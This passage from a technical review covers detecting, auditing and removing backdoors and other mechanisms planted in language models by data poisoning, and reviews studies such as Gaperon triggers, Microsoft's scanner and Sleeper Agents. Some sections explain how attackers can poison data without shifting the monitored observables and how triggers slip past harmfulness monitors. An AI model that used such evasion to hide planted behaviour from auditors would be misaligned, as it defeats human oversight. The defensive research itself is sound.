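|---|---|
| Original model | 2.24% |
| Retrained with unchanged weights | 2.96% |
| Retrained with a multiplier of 0 | 0.98% |
| Retrained with a multiplier of 2 | 2.88% |
| Retrained with a multiplier of 4 | 2.16% |

Suppression is clearly visible, but strengthening isn't. The two untampered models differ by 0.72 percentage points, and both strengthened models fall within or just below that range. During training, however, susceptibilities to repeated text rose noticeably sooner in the strengthened models.

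When Chen, Luo and Pan repeated influential samples in training their two larger models, the induction score dipped before it rose. They regard this dip as characteristic of faster circuit formation. An alarm should therefore respond to unusually low scores as well as high ones.

### How much clean runs vary

Clean runs with different random seeds also differ, so a developer needs several of them to know what is normal. Wang and Murfet trained four models with unchanged weights. A fifth clean run would have a one in five chance of forming the circuit earliest. A developer who only ranks the runs would need 19 clean ones for comparison to lower that chance to one in twenty.

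Fewer runs are enough if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. With n clean runs that have mean m and standard deviation s, 95% of further clean runs should fall within

m ± t s √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from a standard statistical table. With four runs the range is 3.6 standard deviations either side of the mean, and with five it is 3.0.

Wang and colleagues' reward model shows how this would work. They trained it five times on the original data and five times on the reweighted data. These are the accuracies in per cent at the end of training, but a developer could do the same calculation at every checkpoint.

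| Score | Clean mean and standard deviation | Range for another clean run | Reweighted mean | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 64.8 to 69.0 | 66.4 | No |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 ± 0.8 | 75.0 to 79.8 | 76.0 | No |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 ± 1.2 | 38.8 to 46.0 | 56.6 | Yes |
| Alarming but harmless prompts, Easy | 96.3 ± 1.1 | 93.0 to 99.6 | 52.2 | Yes |

A developer who recorded only the two overall scores would have noticed nothing, although accuracy on one kind of prompt had almost halved.

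Recording everything, on the other hand, produces too many false alarms. Measuring each of Ji and colleagues' 144 components at all 154 checkpoints gives 22,176 measurements, so a threshold that clean measurements cross 1% of the time would produce about 220 false alarms. It is better to track a few important scores with strict thresholds, and to raise an alarm only when a score stays outside its range for several checkpoints in a row.

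### Keeping enough to replay the run

A developer should choose the scores and thresholds before the main run, since an odd curve is easy to explain away afterwards. The thresholds can come from smaller clean runs that use the same training procedure with different seeds.

The developer also has to save checkpoints often enough. After step 512, Pythia's published checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Induction heads form over only about 800 to 1,200 steps, so that period might contain a single checkpoint, too few to show that a circuit formed a few hundred steps early. Circuit scores take so little compute that the developer can calculate them every few steps during training.

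To replay part of the run, the developer needs the weights, the data order, the random seeds and the training algorithm's internal state. The developer also needs to check the stored files. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) calculated hashes, short fingerprints of a file's contents, for 23 published Pythia checkpoints and found that the files for Pythia-2.8B at steps 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 contained identical weights. Anyone who compared these would have concluded that the model stopped developing. A developer can avoid this by recording a hash when saving each checkpoint and storing it where people who can edit the checkpoints can't reach it.

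After an alarm, the developer should first look for an innocent cause, such as a planned change in the data or the learning rate. If there isn't one, the developer should go back to a checkpoint from before the curve changed and train from it three times: once with the original data, to confirm that the unusual curve returns, once with the suspicious documents removed, and once with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed instead. Chen, Luo and Pan made much the same comparisons. Each replay of a 1,200-step period would take less than 1% of the computation of Pythia's full training run. If the developer hasn't yet identified any suspicious documents, influence scores for the affected component can suggest some, though they take more computation.

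The documents that cause a mechanism to form may not be near the point in training where its score jumps. Induction scores rise suddenly, even though the samples that drive them are spread evenly. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from as early as step 1,000 or as late as step 2,000. All of these replacements worked better than random samples. A replay should therefore start well before the visible change. If it starts from a checkpoint already trained on some of the poison, removing later documents may not make much difference.

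### Large runs without a clean comparison

A company that can afford to train a leading model only once has no clean copy to compare it with, and smaller models are a rough substitute. In the four untreated Pythia models, the induction score at the end of the formation period ranged from 0.30 to 0.51 and didn't rise steadily with size. The synthetic text raised the score by only about 0.05, which is too little to detect in a larger model by extrapolating from these scores.

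Replaying part of the run avoids this problem because the replays themselves provide the comparison. But the developer needs a reason to be suspicious before trying it.

Legitimate changes can also set off alarms. Code, XML and LaTeX were common among the samples that sped up the formation of induction heads, so a developer who adds more technical text early in training might see the same early rise that an attack would cause. Unstable training can also trigger an alarm. Urdshals and colleagues got a very large learning coefficient for the smallest Pythia model at step 90,000, which they attribute to instability in the original run. They left out later checkpoints of every model for the same reason. A developer can test a planned data change on small models first and adjust the expected curves, but an insider could use that change to hide an attack.

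### Mechanisms that nobody is measuring

A circuit score can only track a circuit that researchers already know about, and general measurements can be hard to interpret without knowing the mechanism. In the study of connected paths on grids, the model's overall susceptibility to grid density fell towards zero during training, which showed only that the model had adapted to the mixture of densities. To see how it was learning about connected paths, the researchers had to restrict the measurement to sites that must be occupied for a path to exist, which they could do because they knew the rule they wanted the model to learn.

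A mechanism spread over several components is even harder to notice. In Pythia-1B, removing all eight first-layer heads together did far more damage than removing each one alone did in total. The heads' combined sensitivity correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71), but hardly at all with the effect of removing them together (0.03). A developer who watches components one at a time could miss a change in what they do as a group.

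Crosscoders might help because they don't need a list of known mechanisms. But *Crosscoding Through Time* found that features kept changing even after the model's accuracy had levelled off, so a developer would have to distinguish a planted feature from many normal changes. Nobody appears to have tried this on a poisoned model.

An attacker who knows which observables a developer records can try to poison the data without changing them. Each observable rules out one direction of change to the data, and a large dataset has far more directions than a developer has observables. With 74,508 training pairs and 15 observables, as in the reward-model experiment, at least 74,493 independent ways of reweighting the pairs have no first-order effect on any observable. Most of these reweightings would be useless to an attacker, and larger changes might still show up through effects that the linear calculation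 leaves out. Side effects could also expose an attack. When Wang and Murfet added long runs of brackets to their corpus, the model's responses to numbers changed too. Keeping some observables secret would make such side effects harder for an attacker to avoid.

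## Inspecting a finished model for implanted mechanisms

Someone who downloads or buys a model can't watch it train. They must use its weights, and sometimes those of the base model it came from, to work out whether anyone planted something in it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that ordinary malware scanning doesn't help, because a backdoor is a learned behaviour, not malicious code in the file. What an auditor should look for depends on how planted behaviours appear inside a network, and researchers have traced only a few of them in detail.

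### Inside a backdoored model

The best-studied examples are in Gaperon, a family of open English–French language models. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether these triggers have a circuit of their own. They used activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs, copy one component's output from one run into the other, and measure how far the prediction moves. To find the heads that carry the trigger, they compared prompts containing the real phrase with prompts containing a fake one. To find the heads that normally carry the output language, they compared French or German passages with English ones. They then took the ten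 most influential heads from each comparison and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten that share k heads,

J = k / (20 − k)

J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would usually share none.

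Much of this backdoor runs through heads that the model also uses for ordinary French and German, so a defender who searches for a separate, foreign part might find nothing. The overlap doesn't show that the whole backdoor reuses existing parts, since between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the language list. Some overlap was also likely from the start, because any trigger that makes a model write French must raise the probability of French words. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

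Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. They describe three stages:

- **Composition.** In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's tokens into the last position of the text, where the model predicts the next word. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20–25%.
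- **Propagation.** The signal passes through layers 8 to 30 at that one position. Replacing the activations there, in any one layer, removes nearly all of the effect.
- **Readout.** The feed-forward block of the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. This step accounts for about 63% of the effect.

An auditor who disabled heads one at a time would see almost no change, because so many of them help recognise the phrase. The last position is a bottleneck, but the model's ordinary predictions also pass through it. Kulumba and colleagues' findings cover only one trigger in one model, and their results for the German trigger were too inconsistent to use.

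A backdoor can also respond to an inexact version of its trigger. Five of the six orders of the three Latin words switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order did so about 70% of the time. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million parameters, although other models needed more of the phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words the attacker hadn't used in training could produce harmful responses. Defenders therefore don't have to recover a trigger exactly to show that a model has a backdoor.

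The same paper describes how a trigger moves a harmful request's internal representation towards those of harmless requests and away from where it would be without the trigger. A monitor that only checks whether the model represents a request as harmful would therefore probably let the triggered request through.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the suspect model

A trigger can be several tokens long, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so nobody can try every phrase. Searching with gradients hasn't worked well either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) notes that gradient search reached a recall of about 0.16 in one public competition, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

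Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft shorten the search for triggers by extracting poisoned data from the model itself. They give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Backdoored models often produce text they have memorised from fine-tuning, including complete poisoned examples. Their scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, looks for strings that recur in the output and cuts them into candidate triggers.

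It then places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a backdoor. One is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate:

a = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is how strongly token i of the prompt attends to token j of the candidate, m is the number of prompt tokens, and n is the number of candidate tokens. The average attention tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request. The scanner also checks whether the candidate makes the output more predictable and changes it substantially. These signs are clearest when a backdoor always produces the same sentence, and weaker when its output varies, as with insecure code.

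This method requires the least of the current ones. It doesn't need a clean base model, further training or knowledge of what the backdoor does. Khilar reports that it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* gives the number of clean models as 13 and adds that, on the harder task of insecure code, the scanner rebuilt working triggers for most of the backdoored models.

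Zero false alarms in 13 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the scanner wrongly flags a share p of clean models, the chance that 13 independent clean models all pass is (1 − p)¹³. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

At one-sided 95% confidence, the false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. Suppose an auditor scans 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A scanner that catches 36 in 41 would find about 9 of them. With a false-positive rate of 21%, it would also flag about 200 clean models, so fewer than one in twenty flagged models would have a backdoor. The true rate may well be far lower, but to show that it is below 1%, the researchers would have to scan 299 clean models without a false positive. The 21% bound also assumes that the clean models in the test resemble those the auditor will scan.

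The scanner's main weakness is that it depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, and their method works better on fixed trigger phrases than on triggers that depend on context. Two other groups had less success with the extraction step. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, sampled 2,000 continuations from each of their backdoored models and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's output. The highest-ranked trigger token came 2,950th. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't try the scanner's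 later steps, but those steps can only score candidates that the model has leaked.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the auditor knows what the backdoor does and wants to find what triggers it. They look for a change to the model's activations that produces the bad behaviour, then interpret that change with a sparse autoencoder. In models with toy backdoors, this recovered triggers that were ideas rather than specific strings, but it failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

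### Comparing weights with a clean base model

An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see exactly what fine-tuning changed, but it is hard to tell a backdoor from everything else the model learned.

Khilar's method looks for the trigger. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the matrices that read that token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates

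σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

z(k) = [σ(k) − μ(k)] / s(k)

ΔW is the difference between a matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a trusted model, and x(k) is the vector that represents token k when it reaches that matrix. The average is over the matrices that take this vector as input at one place in the network. μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) when the auditor compares clean fine-tuned models with each other.

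The second step is essential because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Suppose a common word has a σ of 10 in the suspect model, and clean models average 9.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its z is 0.5. A trigger token with a σ of 4, where clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z of 6. Ranking by z puts the trigger first, even though the common word has the higher σ.

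Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then applied it to 14 new backdoored models of two types. In all 14, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The method needs about five clean fine-tuned models for comparison and doesn't require running the suspect model, which helps when running it might be dangerous.

But the trace the method finds isn't the mechanism. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The largest models in these tests had about 500 million parameters. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing) fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

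Petrowitsch and colleagues instead used weight differences to look for the hidden behaviour. They took the matrices through which each layer adds to the model's internal state and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which fine-tuning changed them. They then translated each direction into a ranked list of words by estimating how the later layers would transform it. If a trigger makes the model generate text about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

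They tested five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter model and trained one of them in two ways. The table shows how high a word for the hidden behaviour ranked among the 72,558 tokens, with the same translation method used for weights and activations. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Rank from weights | Rank from activations |
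|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating one hostile sentence | A string | 2 | 105 |
| Bringing up whales | A string | 1 | 2 |
| Complying with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | A rare word | 7 | 3,731 |
| Complying with harmful requests (LoRA) | A rare word | 1 | 23,906 |
| Bringing up whales | Any question about classical music | 4 | 40 |
| Criticising Elon Musk | Any question about Musk | 20 | 2,126 |

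The weight comparison's excellent results are partly misleading. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For the LoRA version of harmful compliance, they searched for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which ranked just as high in the control. The method had detected that fine-tuning involved refusals, not that a trigger switched them off. When the researchers adapted the method to search for triggers, it ranked three of the five at or near the top, but the controls also gave similar results. A model that has only seen a phrase many times in training can look much like one with a backdoor.

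The score also depends on knowing the right word. A real auditor would have to read the lists and notice that "whale" stands out from the common words around it. The poisoned examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If they were a tiny part of a large, mostly legitimate dataset, the main directions of change would mostly reflect the legitimate examples.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a language model to look for a backdoor that made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host. A script summarised the weight change from fine-tuning as a one-page list of the words it affected most. The language model then compared this list with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to do.

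The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. This rate is much more certain than the scanner's because the reviewer was tested on so many clean models, and its one-sided 95% upper confidence bound is about 4%. When the statement said that the redirect was intended, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47, so it could take the purpose of a change into account.

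However, the method missed all 48 backdoored LoRA models and all 12 models whose backdoor changed a single character of the host name. Bulut also couldn't show that the language model did better than a short script that applied fixed rules to the same page.

Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect on six example tasks, listed the words that the suspect made more likely, and gave the list to the same reviewer, which flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared output probabilities on ordinary text, and "whale" ranked first even for one of their whale-backdoored models that never mentioned whales in its answers to ordinary prompts. Backdoors can therefore slightly change a model's predictions even when the trigger is absent, and an auditor who has the base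 model should try this comparison before anything more elaborate.

### Comparing activations

The activation ranks in the table come from running both models on ordinary text and averaging the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. This works only if the backdoor leaves a trace on text that doesn't trigger it. The whale string left a clear trace, while harmful compliance left hardly any.

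If the auditor has prompts that trigger the backdoor, sparse autoencoders can separate its effect from other differences between the original and fine-tuned models. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. Sparse autoencoders trained on the difference between the two models' activations scored 0.40 on a scale that nominally ran to 1. Crosscoders, trained on both sets of activations side by side, mostly scored below 0.02.

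The score of 0.40 was in fact the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, or 125 out of 2,500. But 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could find only a quarter of them. The score was essentially F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The autoencoder's best feature was active only on triggered samples, but the test couldn't show whether it would have caught the other three-quarters. The crosscoders' failure is a warning for anyone hoping to use them to find planted features in a series of checkpoints. However, this was one small model, and 40% of its fine-tuning data was poisoned.

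A feature that detects a trigger may also do little to cause the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on two Gaperon models and searched for features that respond to the triggers but not to ordinary text or requests for translation. Halfway through the larger model, the best features for the French and German triggers both had an F1 of 0.95. The researchers then artificially activated such features on ordinary English prompts. A French feature made the model switch language 95% of the time, but no German feature at that depth did so more than 7% of the time. They suggest this is because the models saw very little German in training.

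An auditor could use either kind of feature as an alarm, but would first have to find it. Antoun and colleagues picked theirs from thousands of candidates by testing them on prompts that contained the triggers. Without those prompts, an auditor would have a long list of features and no obvious way to tell which ones someone had planted.

### Probes

A probe needs much less computation than a sparse autoencoder, but the auditor has to decide in advance what the probe should detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. An auditor can use such probes without knowing the trigger, but needs a good guess about the kind of misbehaviour.

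Probes that distinguish French from English can miss a trigger that makes a model write French. Kulumba and colleagues trained such a probe at every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, and all of them recognised natural French. When the prompt was English followed by the French trigger, the probes in layers 17 to 26 classified it as English, even though the signal that would make the model write French was already there. The probes reliably classified it as French only at the last layer. Simple non-linear probes missed the signal too.

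Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that normally separates the two languages. They couldn't confirm this geometrically, because in most of those layers French and English weren't separated along any stable direction. Either way, a defender who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor, even though its only effect is to produce French.

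### Asking whether an output has an unusual cause

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender learns what a model's internal activity normally looks like, then flags any output that arises from unusual activity, even if the output itself seems fine. The defender doesn't have to guess what the implanted behaviour is. In principle, this method could catch a backdoor the first time someone uses it.

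One version, called Watch the Weights, monitors the model in use. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model, records the range of activations that ordinary prompts produce along them, and flags any prompt whose activations fall outside that range. According to Khilar, it caught between 56% and 100% of prompts containing the trigger while flagging at most 1% of ordinary ones. It needs the base model, and it can reveal a backdoor only after someone has sent the trigger.

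Haselhorst and colleagues developed a version that an auditor can use before deployment. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This gives them a reference model that should behave internally like the suspect, except where those prompts gave it nothing to copy. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the differences across layers:

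s(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is a layer's activations at the last token of prompt x. A high score means the suspect model is doing something on this prompt that the reference model never learned. The public reference model doesn't have to be the suspect's base model, so this is one of the few methods that could work on a model poisoned during pretraining.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts and checked whether the groups most closely related to each backdoor came first. A variant that compares only the directions of the activations scored between 0.30 and 0.74 for eight backdoors, where 1 is a perfect top ten and a random order scores about 0.02 or less. The backdoors came from several sources, and some responded to a subject or an emotional tone instead of a fixed phrase.

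To do this without knowing the backdoor, an auditor needs prompts very close to its trigger. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, prompts that set it off scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that only came close scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor that responds to racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 and 0.5, so the near misses looked almost ordinary. The researchers had added some related groups of prompts to their collection by hand. They argue that any large collection would include prompts close enough to the trigger, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a trigger that is a rare string.

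An adversary who optimises against an internal monitor can often defeat it, as shown by Khilar and by Petrowitsch and colleagues. However, Haselhorst and colleagues tried one such attack on their own method, and it failed unless it also weakened the backdoor. Using several kinds of inspection makes evasion harder, because in tests by Petrowitsch and colleagues, the changes that hid a backdoor from weight comparisons left it visible in activations, and vice versa.

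### Mechanisms with no trigger and no fixed output

Researchers tested most of these methods only on backdoors they had added by fine-tuning, and nearly all of those had a trigger. A mechanism attack might have neither a trigger nor a characteristic output, as with the attack that favours counting in the bracket task. Nobody has tested whether any of these methods would detect such an attack.

Trigger reconstruction doesn't work on such a model because there is no trigger to find. The scanner might extract some of the attacker's training strings, but they would look like all the others, and putting a phrase from them in front of a prompt would not change the model's behaviour.

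Weight comparison needs a clean base model, which doesn't exist if the attacker poisoned the pretraining data. A developer could compare against an early checkpoint instead, but the difference would then include everything else the model had learned since. The methods also produce their results as words, which suits a backdoor about whales but not a rule about brackets. The closest case tested is the harmful compliance backdoor, whose behaviour no single word names, and its LoRA version looked no different from the control.

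An auditor who knew to look for the two bracket rules could probably distinguish them with a probe, but testing the model on a string such as ))(( would be simpler. An auditor can also measure circuits that researchers already understand, such as the induction circuit, without comparing weights.

Anomaly detection looks like the best candidate for finding mechanisms that nobody has thought of, because it assumes neither a trigger nor a particular output. It would fail if the mechanism were active on ordinary prompts, since the reference model would learn to copy it. It might succeed with the bracket rules. Both rules give the same answers on ordinary strings, so a reference model that initially checks for nesting might keep doing so while learning to match a suspect model that counts brackets. The two models would then differ on ))((. But the reference model might instead learn to count from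 matching the suspect's activations.

Researchers could test this with little compute, because Wang and Murfet's bracket networks are tiny. They could match a nesting network to a counting one, then compare their activations on strings like that one. This would show whether the method can detect a difference in mechanism that ordinary data doesn't reveal. Even if it can, an auditor of a large language model would still have to find prompts on which an unknown mechanism behaves differently.

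## Removing an implanted mechanism and testing that it is gone

A developer who finds a planted mechanism can always discard the model, but that may waste months of training. Less drastic remedies range from disabling a few components, which can take seconds, to retraining the whole model on cleaner data. The quicker remedies often stop the unwanted behaviour without removing the mechanism that produces it, so the developer also has to test whether the behaviour can return.

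### Disabling or editing the responsible parts

Ablation means disabling a component, usually by replacing its output with zero or an average. Antoun and colleagues ablated sparse-autoencoder features halfway through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French fell from 82% to 3%, and the share it continued in German fell from 92% to 0%.

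The features that worked came from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the output of an attention layer, the researchers found a feature that detected the French trigger perfectly, but ablating the features there had no effect on the language switch. A feature can therefore detect a trigger reliably without being useful for removing the behaviour. The researchers had also trained these autoencoders on text that contained the triggers. With autoencoders trained without the triggers, 39% of triggered prompts still switched language after the best valid ablations.

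A developer can also edit the weights permanently. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) do this in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assuming that the developer already knows the trigger. They compare triggered and ordinary prompts to find a direction for the backdoor, then change the weights so that the later layers can't write along that direction. Anthropic used a similar comparison to find directions for character traits. Across six attacks, the average success rate fell from over 99% to 1.7% in a Gemma model and 5% in a Qwen model, each with 4 billion parameters.

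If the backdoor came in a LoRA adapter and the developer has the clean base model, deleting the adapter removes the backdoor completely, as Fu and Gao (2026) confirmed in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. But the developer also loses everything useful that the adapter had learned.

### When ordinary abilities use the same parts

In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, removing the backdoor direction alone made the model give harmful responses 14 percentage points more often. The direction overlapped with those that the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so the edit weakened both. To protect refusals, they instead calculate

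u = b − RRᵀb

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, b is the backdoor direction with length 1, R contains four directions associated with refusal, and u is the part of b that lies outside them. After the edit, bᵀW′ is zero, so the layer no longer writes along b. RᵀW′ still equals RᵀW, so the layer's contribution to refusals is unchanged. With a further correction for the effects of edits to earlier layers, the increase in harmful responses fell from 14 points to 5.8.

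The edit must be larger when b overlaps with the refusal directions. If a share s of b's squared length lies within those directions, the size of the edit is ‖bᵀW‖ / √(1 − s). This is twice the size needed without overlap when s is 0.75, and ten times when s is 0.99. If b lies entirely within the refusal directions, u is zero and no edit can both remove the backdoor and preserve refusals. Consistent with this, the method did worst on backdoors whose planted response was itself a refusal, leaving attack success rates of up to 15.5%.

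Gaperon's triggers partly reuse the heads that handle ordinary French and German. When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the shared heads, the models got worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. In the two larger models, ablation had no significant effect on French, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that they didn't depend on those heads. Overwriting the activations at the last position of the text stopped the French trigger but sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Kulumba and colleagues didn't measure how much this would reduce the model's ordinary abilities.

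Mechanism attacks would often be even harder to undo than backdoors. A backdoored model already behaves normally without the trigger, so a repair only has to make it do the same when the trigger is present. A network that has learned to count brackets instead of checking their nesting uses the counting rule on every string, so it has no normal behaviour to return to. Ablating that rule would leave it unable to do the task.

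### Further training on clean data

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), the best-known warning about further training, described models trained to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that such behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave, may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

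Later experiments confirm that training on clean data alone does not reliably remove a backdoor. In Kim and colleagues' tests, clean fine-tuning left average attack success rates of 69% in Gemma and 65% in Qwen, though rates varied widely between attacks. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a backdoored search model that still behaved very differently on triggered queries after up to 30 passes through 27,500 clean examples, even when the researchers had first pruned 30% of its weights. The method does sometimes work, as when Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated one backdoor with 100,000 clean examples.

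Training a model to ignore a known trigger is much faster. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted backdoors in six models, then continued training them on ordinary text with one trigger inserted into 1% of the samples. Twenty training steps were more than enough to suppress that trigger's backdoor, while twenty steps on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on any of the backdoors.

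Removing one backdoor has sometimes removed others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against a trigger for German also suppressed one for French. This suggests that a developer who doesn't know the trigger could plant a decoy backdoor and then train it away, hoping to remove the original with it. Huang and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter agent. Planting the decoy erased the original backdoor in about 56% of 115 experiments. In 35 of the 40 runs they reported in detail, the original worked less than 5% of the time after they trained the decoy away.

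But a developer can't tell from the decoy whether the original backdoor is gone. In the search model from *Backdoor in the Loop*, one decoy's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0% as intended, while the original backdoor survived. Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors producing a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor. Removal carried over best from one backdoor to another when both required similar internal changes, but a developer can't check for that similarity without knowing the original trigger.

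### Adversarial training on internal activations

Ordinary adversarial training needs inputs that set off the bad behaviour, and the defender usually doesn't know the trigger. Latent adversarial training avoids this by changing the model's activations directly. In the version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each round has two steps:

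δ* = argmin L(bad answer | activations + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

w ← a step that lowers L(good answer | activations + δ*)

The developer uses an optimiser to find a small change to the model's activations that makes a bad answer as likely as possible, then trains the model to give a good answer despite that change. A trigger also has to work by changing activations, so a model that resists a wide range of such changes may resist the trigger.

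The researchers tried this on five models with backdoors that made them give harmful answers. They scored the answers with a reward model that gives safer answers higher scores. For one backdoor, triggered answers scored −12.9 at first, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after preference training with latent attacks. Answers without the trigger scored 4.3. The method improved all five models and lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. The weakest result was 0.0 with the trigger and 3.9 without it, so that backdoor probably still had some effect.

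Sheshadri and colleagues' results show that a developer can greatly weaken some backdoors without knowing the trigger. But the developer has to know roughly what the bad answers look like, which may not be possible for a mechanism attack. The researchers also go too far in suggesting that their results solve the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, because they tested different models, all under 10 billion parameters, with keyword triggers.

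### Unlearning the poison or retraining without it

If the developer has identified the poisoned examples, unlearning is meant to produce the model that training without them would have produced. A common method is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss on those examples. Earlier work had found that poisoning can make summarisation models copy sentences from the source instead of rephrasing it. Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent on poisoned summarisation models and restored 94–96% of the original tendency to rephrase, using a sixth to a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. The poisoning had no trigger, so this is useful evidence that unlearning can reverse a general change in how a model works, although the researchers measured the change only in the model's outputs.

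*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, reports that their success against poisoning depends heavily on the attack and its setting. One method could no longer preserve an image classifier's accuracy when the number of mislabelled images to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Retraining from scratch is the most expensive remedy, and any poison the developer failed to identify will plant the backdoor again, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. They designed an unlearning method for cases where the developer has found only some of the poison. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

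After a mechanism attack, even retraining on clean data may not produce the mechanism the developer wants. In the bracket task, removing the attacker's additions would only restore the original odds, which already favoured a model that counts brackets. A developer who wants the model to check nesting would do better to add correctly labelled strings such as ))((.

### Reweighting data as a repair

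Wang and Murfet almost completely prevented the induction circuit from forming by giving zero weight, from the start of training, to the tokens that support it. The experiment doesn't show that the same weights would remove a circuit that has already formed, so a developer may not be able to remove a mechanism by reversing the method that could have planted it.

This will probably be harder, because a token with zero weight contributes nothing to the gradient. Zero weights can keep a circuit from forming by removing the training signal that would build it, but once the circuit exists, they only remove the signal that maintains it. The circuit might fade slowly as other training changes the same parameters, or it might stay. Negative weights would push against the circuit, but they would also train the model to do worse on ordinary repeated text. Luo, Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments,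 in which deleting or reweighting influential examples had little effect, also suggest that removal is harder.

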